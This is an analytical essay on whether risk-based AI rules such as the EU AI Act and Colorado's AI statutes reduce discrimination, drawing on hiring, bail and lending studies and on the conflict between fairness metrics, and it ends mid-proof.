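# Does risk-based AI governance reduce discrimination? The claim and the evidence

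## What the claim says and what the law now requires

Under risk-based AI governance, a company or public body has more duties the more harm its automated system could do. A spam filter brings almost none, but if software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, someone has to assess it, test it for bias, correct it and keep monitoring it. The European Union and the US state of Colorado adopted laws of this kind in 2024, and some companies have similar internal policies. Supporters claim, among other things, that the approach reduces discrimination.

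For example, a woman applies for a warehouse job through an employer's website. Software scores her CV, and the recruiter opens only the hundred highest-scoring files out of a thousand. The provider is the firm that built and sells the software. The deployer is the employer, which uses it to make decisions about people. The score is the system's output, and whether she gets an interview and then the job is the outcome. She doesn't see her own score or anyone else's, so she has no way of noticing if her sex affected it.

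If the vendor fed applicants' sex into the model and the model scored women lower because of it, that would be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or age. The rough European equivalent is direct discrimination, which Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, describes as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of such a characteristic. If the model instead has no data on sex but lowers scores for employment gaps, and more women than men have gaps because they raised children, that may be disparate impact (roughly, indirect discrimination in Europe), which is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. As Deman points out, most AI systems use neutral data that correlate with protected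 traits, so direct discrimination is often hard to establish.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied, and the top hundred files belong to 64 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 12.8% and 7.2%, so women's rate is about 0.56 of men's. Anyone with the data can calculate that ratio, but deciding whether the employer has a good enough reason to penalise career gaps takes a legal judgement.

### The procedure, from classification to monitoring

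The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) contains the fullest legal version of the procedure, which begins by classifying systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels: unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or no risk. CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring are high-risk, so firms may sell and use them only if they meet certain duties. Classification matters because a system placed in a lower class avoids nearly all the later requirements. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which interviewed developers, sellers and users, warned that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

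The provider and the deployer have separate duties in the next step, assessment. Under the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how they could arise in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so it largely excludes discrimination such as a recruiter passing over women whom the system scored highly.

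Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* lists public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is not on the list, so the warehouse company could use its CV-scoring software without an Article 27 assessment, even though the software is high-risk.

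Article 9 then requires the provider to test the system before it reaches the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. It does not prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. Article 10 adds rules on the data used for training, validation and testing. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act this year, summarises the core duty, which is to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

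To compare results by ethnicity, a tester needs to know people's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. A new Article 4a, in the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, lets providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias. Deman fairly objects to this last condition, which the new article carries over from the old text, that if bias monitoring never ends, nobody can say when the bias has been corrected. Deployers may now use sensitive data for the same purpose, but the article expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

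Article 9 sets an order of preference for mitigation, meaning any change intended to reduce a disparity. The provider should first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control what it cannot remove, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act does not require the gap between 12.8% and 7.2% to close, and the firm selling the product initially decides how much of it is tolerable.

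Article 14 covers human oversight. According to Deman, it requires the provider to build the system so that a person can understand its limits, spot anomalies, and override or stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. But Deman cites research showing that people supervise automated systems poorly, partly because of this tendency and partly because they bring biases of their own.

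Article 9 requires the provider to update its risk analysis with data from systems already in use. Deman describes Article 15 as dealing with systems that continue to learn, whose biased outputs can become later training data. Outside scrutiny is limited at first. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list that involve an independent certification body, so the vendor of a hiring tool certifies its own product. Public authorities can investigate later, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the vendor's required documentation by asking the market surveillance authority for it.

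### Five premises

For all this to leave the applicant better off, five separate things have to be true.

1. **The rules cover the risky systems, and somebody assesses them.** This fails if the vendor classifies its product as low-risk, if an exemption applies, or if the firm simply does not do the work.
2. **Assessment finds the discrimination that exists.** A vendor may compare women with men and never look at older women, or test on data that do not resemble the employer's applicants.
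3. **Mitigation reduces it in the model.** The vendor drops the penalty for career gaps, say, and the model picks up the same information from something else on the CV.
4. **A fairer model leads to fairer outcomes.** More women reach the recruiter's screen, but the recruiter still has to interview and hire them.
5. **The rules cause all this.** If the vendor would have fixed the model anyway, because a large customer complained, the law deserves no credit for it.

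A procedure that works tolerably well at every step can still reduce discrimination rather little, because each premise depends on the one before and the losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rules bring 80% of the discrimination under assessment, assessors find half of that, mitigation removes half of what they find, and half of the improvement survives the recruiter's choices. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, a reduction of 10%. If firms would have achieved half of that reduction without any law, the law's contribution is 5%. This calculation assumes that the average rate at each step carries over to the next, which may well be wrong, since the crudest discrimination is possibly also the easiest to catch and fix.

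The rules could also reduce discrimination in ways that bypass this chain. An employer might drop a scoring tool because it does not want to defend it, or a rejected applicant's lawyer might obtain a bias test and win a case with it. A weak link is therefore a reason to doubt the usual account of how the rules help, but it doesn't prove that they don't help at all.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

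The European Commission argues that often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring decision or an application for public benefits. It considers existing laws insufficient to deal with this problem. The European Parliament and Council go further by calling bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest" because they protect people from the effects of bias, including discrimination. Their example is a scoring tool for public permits or licences that shuts certain groups out of a service. The example is plausible, but they offer no measurement of how much detection and correction reduce this harm.

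The Colorado General Assembly built a version of the claim into its first AI statute, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which in effect treated following a procedure as fair evidence of protection against discrimination. The statute required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as any unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of a protected characteristic, so it covered both legal concepts. A firm that followed the statute's procedures received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the firm had used such care until the attorney general showed otherwise.

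The most direct challenge to this way of thinking is that the AI Act is really product-safety law. Deman's student thesis from the University of Vienna argues this at length, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, particularly an article by Keketso Kgomosotho. The argument starts from the Act's legal basis. The EU adopted the Act under its power to regulate the internal market, and that power brought with it the technical requirements, documentation and conformity checks that the EU uses for products in general. These tools work well on properties that an engineer can measure, so the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and treats bias as a technical fault to find and reduce.

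Discrimination, by contrast, is a legal conclusion that somebody suffered worse treatment on a prohibited ground without an objective and reasonable justification. Deman reviews the Act's main articles and finds none that settles whether this has happened. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 10 covers data, and Articles 14 and 15 cover how the system is built. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of certain decisions, but this only helps that person understand what happened. A fully compliant system could therefore still discriminate. Deman also finds that the Act's duties apply to individual systems, so none of them covers bias that arises from several systems interacting. The thesis concludes that the Act plays a supporting role, and that discrimination is still legally assessed under the EU's existing equality law.

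This criticism probably weakens the claim less than it first seems to. The Act ties its bias duties to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", so a provider that looks only at error rates has arguably not met them. The equality bodies' access to documents also links the technical file to the people who can bring a discrimination case. Deman accepts that the Act substantially lowers the risk of bias, but that concession needs as much caution as the criticism, since both rest on a reading of legal texts, with no case law or results to check them against. The criticism is strongest against premises two and four, because a vendor can pass every test it set itself without anyone having asked whether the remaining gap is justified or what the employer did with the scores.

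Other opponents' objections concern who may regulate and how, and have little to do with whether the procedure reduces discrimination. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 Act. The company argues that parts of the Act violate the free speech and equal protection guarantees of the US Constitution, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy and civil rights group that supports this kind of state regulation. The US Department of Justice moved to intervene on the company's side. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that President Trump had already singled out the statute as "excessive State regulation" in an executive order of December 2025.

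### Where the law stands in late 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been postponed. Members of the European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, which describes the risk-based approach as intact. Under the final regulation on EUR-Lex, signed on 8 July, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 9, 10 and 14, and the deployer's impact assessment under Article 27, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page places in one of the postponed sections.

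Legislators agreed to the delay because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply and the national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. The Act's first bans have still been in force since February 2025, ordinary equality law still applies, and providers can already use the Article 4a permission to prepare their bias tests.

The exemption for existing systems may matter as much as the new date. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, once one unit has been lawfully sold, further units of the same type and model may be sold without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A CV-scoring tool launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged could stay outside the regime indefinitely. The exemption is not open-ended for systems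 intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. In private hiring and lending, premise one therefore doesn't hold for every system, and how many are exempt depends on how often vendors redesign their products.

Colorado's 2024 Act was due to apply from 1 February 2026. Legislators postponed it once, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

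| | SB 24-205 (2024, since replaced) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, at least yearly and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, data correction, appeal | Description of the system's role, data correction, human review where commercially reasonable |
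| Liability under state anti-discrimination law | No specific rule | Confirmed, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

The provisions that survive are mostly rights for individuals. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both bills, defended the replacement in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, arguing that people who lose a job or a home to automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. These rights have some value, especially when the data are wrong, but they do little about disparate impact. Even a complete explanation shows a rejected applicant only her own file. The disparity is a difference between two groups' selection rates, which the new Act does not require anyone to calculate.

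Complying with the new statute is no defence to a discrimination claim. Marmor and colleagues also point to a clause that voids contracts in which one firm agrees to cover another's liability for its own discriminatory acts, which could give vendors a financial reason to test their products. Enforcement of the statute's notice and review duties looks modest by comparison. Only the attorney general can bring a case over them, normally after giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs four-tenths of one full-time post.

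Neither of the two best-known laws has yet produced outcomes to study. There are no hiring rates from before and after the AI Act's high-risk duties, and Colorado's impact assessments will never be compulsory under the 2024 Act. Evidence on the premises has to come from narrower rules such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools; from US fair lending law, where the federal government is retreating from disparate impact; and from experiments and live systems that no AI statute governed. Premise five is the hardest to test this way because testing it requires comparing firms under the rules with similar firms outside them. From December 2027, the EU's exemption for older systems will provide both groups, but vendors will have partly chosen their group by deciding when to launch.

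## What would count as a reduction in discrimination

People who say that a bias rule or a fairness programme worked may mean any of four things:

1. Someone produced a document, such as an impact assessment or a bias audit.
2. A fairness metric improved when the provider tested the model.
3. The live system's outputs became more equal.
4. People's outcomes became more equal, so that the groups' chances of getting the job, the loan or the release from jail moved closer together.

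Each can happen without the next. Evidence is also scarcer further down the list, because documents are easy to count and someone else usually holds the records of outcomes.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can complete the required bias audit of a hiring tool without reducing discrimination. The audits must be independent, annual and public, and they cover race and sex. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An audit with a ratio of 0.5 satisfies the law as fully as one with a ratio of 1.0, although the employer could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

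Good test results don't guarantee equal outputs for real applicants. The hiring-software vendor pymetrics has applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and its models use the results to decide whom to recommend for a position. The company tries to remove bias from every model it builds. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The paper also analyzes each position separately, as US guidelines do. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Six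 in ten applicants gave no race, so the true figures could differ. The records also don't show how the models would have performed without the debiasing, which may have reduced the disparities considerably.

Equal algorithmic outputs can also lead to unequal outcomes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied Kentucky, where judges receive algorithmic recommendations when they set bail, the conditions for release before trial. Judges varied in how far they followed the recommendations. Among defendants with identical risk scores, lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants in how often they got lenient bail.

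Often nobody can check this last step. Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, searches for candidates with commercial software and sends employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of five years of the agency's records, found that it does not systematically collect data on what happens after the shortlist. Even if its shortlists were perfectly equal, the agency might never learn whether employers' hiring was equal too.

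### Reduced compared with what?

Whether something reduces discrimination depends on what it is compared with, and that depends on who is asking. A provider will usually compare its system with the same system before mitigation. A public body deciding whether to buy the system may care more about how it compares with the human decisions it would replace. Judging a law requires comparing what organisations do under it with what the same organisations would have done without it.

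Bail decisions in New York City show why a racial gap in outcomes may not be an accurate measure of discrimination. Judges there have to release most defendants while limiting the risk that they miss court or get arrested again. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Part of that gap could reflect real differences in risk. The court records don't show how much, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

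The economists addressed this problem by using the nearly random way in which cases reach judges. If a judge releases almost everyone, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is close to the true rate for all her defendants. Since her cases are roughly a random draw, it is also close to the true rate for other judges' defendants. No judge in the data is that lenient, so the economists extrapolated from the most lenient ones, separately for each race. They used the two resulting rates to rescale each judge's release figures and compare defendants who posed the same risk. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained.

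*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined a machine learning model trained without data on race or ethnicity. The model recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

Now suppose that mitigation brings the model's gap down from 8 points to 5, an invented figure, and that the courts follow its recommendations.

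| Comparison | Gap in the comparison case | Verdict on the corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before mitigation | 8 points | Gap falls by 3 |
| The judges it replaced | 4.2 points | Gap rises by 0.8 |
| The same courts without the rule, if they would have used the uncorrected model | 8 points | Rule cuts the gap by 3 |
| The same courts without the rule, if they would have kept the judges | 4.2 points | Rule widens the gap by 0.8 |
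| The same courts without the rule, if the vendor would have corrected the model anyway | 5 points | Rule changes nothing |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a 3-point cut in the gap to a city whose defendants would have faced a smaller gap if judges had kept deciding without the software. A rule can even do harm when a system passes its tests, if official approval leads courts to adopt software they would otherwise have avoided.

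The example takes both published estimates at face value. The judges' figure describes actual releases, whereas the model's describes recommendations, and the two are comparable only if they cover similar defendants and similar release rates. Other research is more favorable to algorithms. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that pretrial algorithms can be both more accurate than judges and less racially unequal, along with several studies that found mixed results when people and algorithms worked together. The paper also presents a corrected model. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed that difference and had 12.1% less prediction error (mean squared error). These results come from tests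 on past court records and don't show what judges would do with the new scores.

### How much people discriminate

A raw gap in hiring rates is a poor measure of human discrimination, since the applicants may differ in ways that matter for the job. Correspondence studies avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious CVs that are equivalent on average, with names assigned at random, and counting the replies. Any systematic difference in replies must then come from what the names signal.

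Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a very large study of this kind, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies. They aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, every one in a different county, and planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

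The ratio of those two rates is about 0.92, so a gap caused purely by names, which is disparate treatment under US law, would easily pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An employer with that ratio could replace its recruiters with software, report a ratio of 0.85, and still pass even though the gap had widened.

Companies also vary widely around the average. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and expected only about one of those to be a false alarm. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Judges vary too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it,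 while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. So the right baseline for a particular employer or court is its own past decisions, since a national average may be badly off.

Correspondence studies are a limited baseline. This one covers large employers and entry-level jobs, and it stops at the first contact, so it misses bias in interviews and offers. It also misses most disparate impact. Because the CVs are equivalent by design, a penalty for career gaps, like the one in the warehouse example, would never show up as a difference between men and women. The baseline also isn't purely human, since some of the companies used algorithmic screening, as Bommasani and colleagues note. But Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with the outside software behind the companies' job portals, which suggests that algorithms don't explain why some companies discriminate more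 than others.

The two hiring studies don't show that software is worse than recruiters, because they measure different things. In the correspondence study, employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of jobs, which is a minimum for unequal treatment of equivalent CVs. In the pymetrics study, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but that figure counts gaps between real people who played the games differently.

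Bommasani and colleagues draw a more useful contrast from the same data. In the correspondence study, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. Among pymetrics applicants, rejections fell on the same people more often than chance would predict. In a simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Comparing one recruiter with one model can therefore understate the harm when many employers buy from the same vendor, although this clustering is not in itself discrimination.

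Researchers have compared people and software more directly in lending. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders gave US small businesses pandemic loans. The federal government fully guaranteed the loans, so credit risk gave lenders no reason to treat otherwise similar applicants differently. An online marketplace had sent about 280,000 completed applications almost at random to conventional banks or highly automated fintech lenders. The fintech lenders showed no racial gap. At the conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get a loan and 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. This is one of the few studies to measure people's outcomes rather than just a system's outputs. However,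 the software mostly handled routine tasks such as verifying payrolls and did not predict who would repay, so the result is good evidence against human discretion in processing applications but provides little evidence about credit scoring.

Mortgage studies are closer to credit scoring but harder to interpret. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Minority borrowers still paid more for loans from algorithmic lenders. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, object that the underlying research did not account for applicants' credit scores.

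A study of lending in 2018 and 2019 found that lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Race-blind automated underwriting systems also recommended approval less often for Black applicants. After accounting for those recommendations, credit scores, debt and other risk factors, the unexplained gap in denial rates was 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in a well-known study of the early 1990s. The researchers think even this gap overstates disparate treatment, because stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, which suggests that some risk factors were missing from the data. If discrimination means treating equally risky applicants differently because of race, it has probably fallen a lot, although the overall gap in denial rates is still large.

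### What a test of a law would need

To find out whether a law reduces discrimination, researchers need outcomes from before and after it took effect. They need the same data from similar organisations that the law does not cover, and they need to know the race, sex or other protected characteristic of the people concerned. The calculation itself is simple:

effect of the law = (change in the gap where the law applies) − (change in the gap where it does not)

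Suppose the gap in interview rates falls from 6 percentage points to 3 in a city with a bias law, and from 6 to 4 in a similar city without one. The law's estimated effect is the extra 1-point drop. This estimate is valid only if the gap would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the law, which researchers can partly check by comparing how it changed in each city in the years before the law.

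The Barcelona audit shows why a simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough. Galdón-Clavell found that the gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, before the AI Act existed. If a bias law had taken effect in 2019, a researcher making that comparison would have credited the law. Similarly, Bhutta and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall in the unexplained mortgage gap to better compliance with fair lending law, but automated underwriting spread over the same decades, and every US lender was subject to the law, so there is no comparison group.

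A proper comparison is possible where only some organisations change. During the pandemic loan programme, several smaller banks handed their processing to an automated outside provider, and Howell and colleagues compared them with similar banks that did not. Automation raised the share of loans going to Black-owned businesses by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%. AI rules need the same kind of test, comparing organisations that came under the law with similar ones that did not.

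Hiring data are often too incomplete to show a reduction in discrimination. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. A correspondence study would avoid this problem because researchers choose the fictitious applicants' names. They could run one in two cities before and after one of them adopts a law. The study would still measure only disparate treatment up to the first contact, and fictitious applicants can't easily complete a vendor's game-based assessments.

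New York employers also have considerable discretion in deciding whether Local Law 144 applies to them, so they can partly choose whether they fall in the regulated group, much as EU vendors can by timing a launch. Those that publish an audit may be the ones with the most favorable results. A sound study would therefore compare all the employers the law could cover, including those that ignored it, with similar employers elsewhere.

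No published study appears to have done this for New York's Local Law 144, and probably none has for any other rule against AI discrimination, although work on less prominent laws is harder to rule out. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes the research on Local Law 144 as largely about whether firms comply, how well they comply and where the law is weak. For *Null Compliance* (2024), for instance, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, so the study counted documents rather than measuring hiring outcomes. Nobody has yet shown whether such a law made hiring more equal.

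### Withdrawn systems and levelling down

Withdrawing a biased system counts as a reduction in discrimination only if its replacement discriminates less, or if nothing replaces it because the organisation stops making that kind of decision. Suppose an employer finds that its CV-scoring tool is biased and switches it off, much as Amsterdam abandoned a system for screening welfare applicants. Applicants still have to get past whatever replaces the tool. On the New York bail figures, returning from the uncorrected model to the judges would cut the gap from 8 points to 4.2. In the pandemic loan programme, returning from automated to conventional processing would probably have widened the gap.

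Some employers responded to Local Law 144 by avoiding AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Their applicants may be better or worse off, but the law's audits can't show which, because an employer without a tool has nothing to audit.

Levelling down means making groups more equal by worsening results for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. In the warehouse example, 64 of 500 men and 36 of 500 women made the recruiter's list. If the vendor changes the model so that only 36 men get through, both selection rates are 7.2% and the impact ratio is 1.0. There is then no disparity in the live outputs, even though no more women reach the recruiter than before.

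The women may still gain at the next stage. If the employer hires ten people from the list, and everyone on it has the same chance, the expected number of women hired rises from 3.6 to 5, because the women face fewer competitors. When the number of jobs is fixed, what looks like levelling down in the outputs can improve outcomes. Loans and medical treatment are usually different. A bank that closes its approval gap by turning down creditworthy white applicants does not help the Black applicants it was already rejecting.

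Whether that bank has reduced discrimination depends partly on why the gap existed. If loan officers had been approving white applicants because of their race, ending that practice removes some disparate treatment, even though nobody else gets a loan. If the white applicants had qualified on their merits, the bank has only added refusals. The impact ratio is the same in both cases, so anyone claiming a reduction should also publish each group's rate before and after the change.

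## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

A provider that tests a system for bias has to choose a fairness metric, a number it calculates for each group and then compares. The common metrics measure different things, so one model can look fair on some and unfair on others. Better engineering often can't fix this, because when fraud, loan default or reoffending is more common in one group than in another, making some metrics equal across the groups makes others unequal, except in unusual cases.

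Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to flag claimants for fraud investigations. Groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the trait the model predicts, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. These rates are unrealistically high but keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Committed fraud, missed | 100 | 40 |
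| Honest, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Honest, left alone | 400 | 760 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 200 |

### What the metrics measure

People in group A might complain that the agency investigates them far more often than people in group B. The selection rate, here the share of a group that the model flags, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Selection-rate parity, also known as statistical or demographic parity, requires the two rates to be equal. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.4. If the tester instead counts the people the model does not flag, 50% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio is 0.625.

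Selection-rate parity does not depend on who committed fraud. The agency could achieve it by dropping 150 of group A's flags at random and adding 150 people picked at random from group B, so that each group has 350 people flagged. It would then catch about 450 fraudsters instead of 560, and investigate about 250 honest people instead of 140. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law or policy may call for it, but hard to justify when the aim is to predict reoffending.

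An honest claimant has a different complaint, that the agency is investigating her although she did nothing wrong. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest people whom the model flags. The model flags 100 of the 500 honest people in group A (20%) and 40 of the 800 in group B (5%), so an honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation. Equal false positive rates would address her complaint, but a model with equal rates could still miss most of the fraud in one group.

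The false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of fraudsters whom the model fails to flag. It is 20% in both groups. Being missed doesn't harm a fraudster, but the metric matters a great deal when a model allocates help. If this model selected patients for treatment, the people it missed would be sick and get no care. Equal miss rates don't protect honest claimants from being wrongly flagged, since a model that flagged everybody would have a miss rate of zero in both groups.

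Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who did commit fraud. Unequal precision would support a complaint that the model raises false alarms more readily about one group than the other. Here it is 80% in both groups, so an investigator has no reason to take a flag less seriously in one group than in the other. But precision counts only flagged people, so it can't show what share of a group's honest members were flagged.

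Calibration applies to models that produce risk scores. A score is calibrated if people with the same score turn out to have committed fraud equally often, whatever their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to match that frequency, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% committed fraud. The paper points out that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

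Equal precision does not guarantee calibration. In the example, 20% of the unflagged people in group A are fraudsters (100 of 500), compared with 5% in group B (40 of 800), so an unflagged person is more likely to be a fraudster in group A. Calibrated scores can also be very crude. A model could score everybody in group A at 50% and everybody in group B at 20%. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, yet an agency that investigated everyone above 40% would investigate all of group A and nobody in group B.

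All of these metrics compare groups. Individual fairness, an idea from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires similar people to get similar treatment. A claimant could appeal to it if the model flagged her but not a neighbour with a nearly identical file. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, the approach depends on an externally defined measure of similarity for the particular task. Much of the disagreement is then about that measure. If people in group A change address more often because they rent on short leases, people could disagree about whether a claimant with four past addresses is similar to one who has never moved.

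Counterfactual fairness requires the model to treat a person as it would have treated her if she had belonged to the other group. When people say they were discriminated against, they usually mean something close to this, that the same thing would not have happened to them if they were white, or male. To test for it, the tester has to change both the group recorded in the person's file and everything in the file that her group affected. If she would have moved house less often as a member of the other group, her addresses have to change too. Nobody can observe how her life would have gone, so the tester needs a causal model of how group membership affects addresses, income and everything else in the file. Two testers with different causal models can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

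### Why the metrics can't all be equal

In the fraud example, if the groups have equal precision and equal miss rates, their false positive rates must differ. To see why, suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p.

1. The group contains N × p fraudsters, and the model flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For each fraudster it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV honest people. At 80% precision that is 0.2/0.8, or one honest person for every four fraudsters.
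3. Multiplying the two gives the number of honest people with a flag. The group has N × (1 − p) honest people in all, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate. N cancels out.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Only the term p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, and it is four times as large in group A.

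Chouldechova uses this formula to show that if two groups have different base rates but equal precision, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the model never flags an honest person, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Otherwise the agency has to give up at least one of the equalities:

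| What the agency does | Precision (A / B) | Miss rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model as it is | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| Drops three-quarters of group A's flags at random | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Flags 120 more honest people in group B | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

If the agency drops the flags, it spares 75 honest people in group A but then misses 400 of that group's 500 fraudsters. Flagging more honest people in group B is levelling down, since it helps nobody in group A. A better model could equalise the error rates less wastefully, but precision would still differ between the groups.

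Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, honest people have the same average score in both groups, and fraudsters have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

The proof is short enough to work through in the example. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to its number of fraudsters, because 100 people with a score of 30% include 30 fraudsters, and so on for every score. Let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of fraudsters, the same in both groups:

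Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

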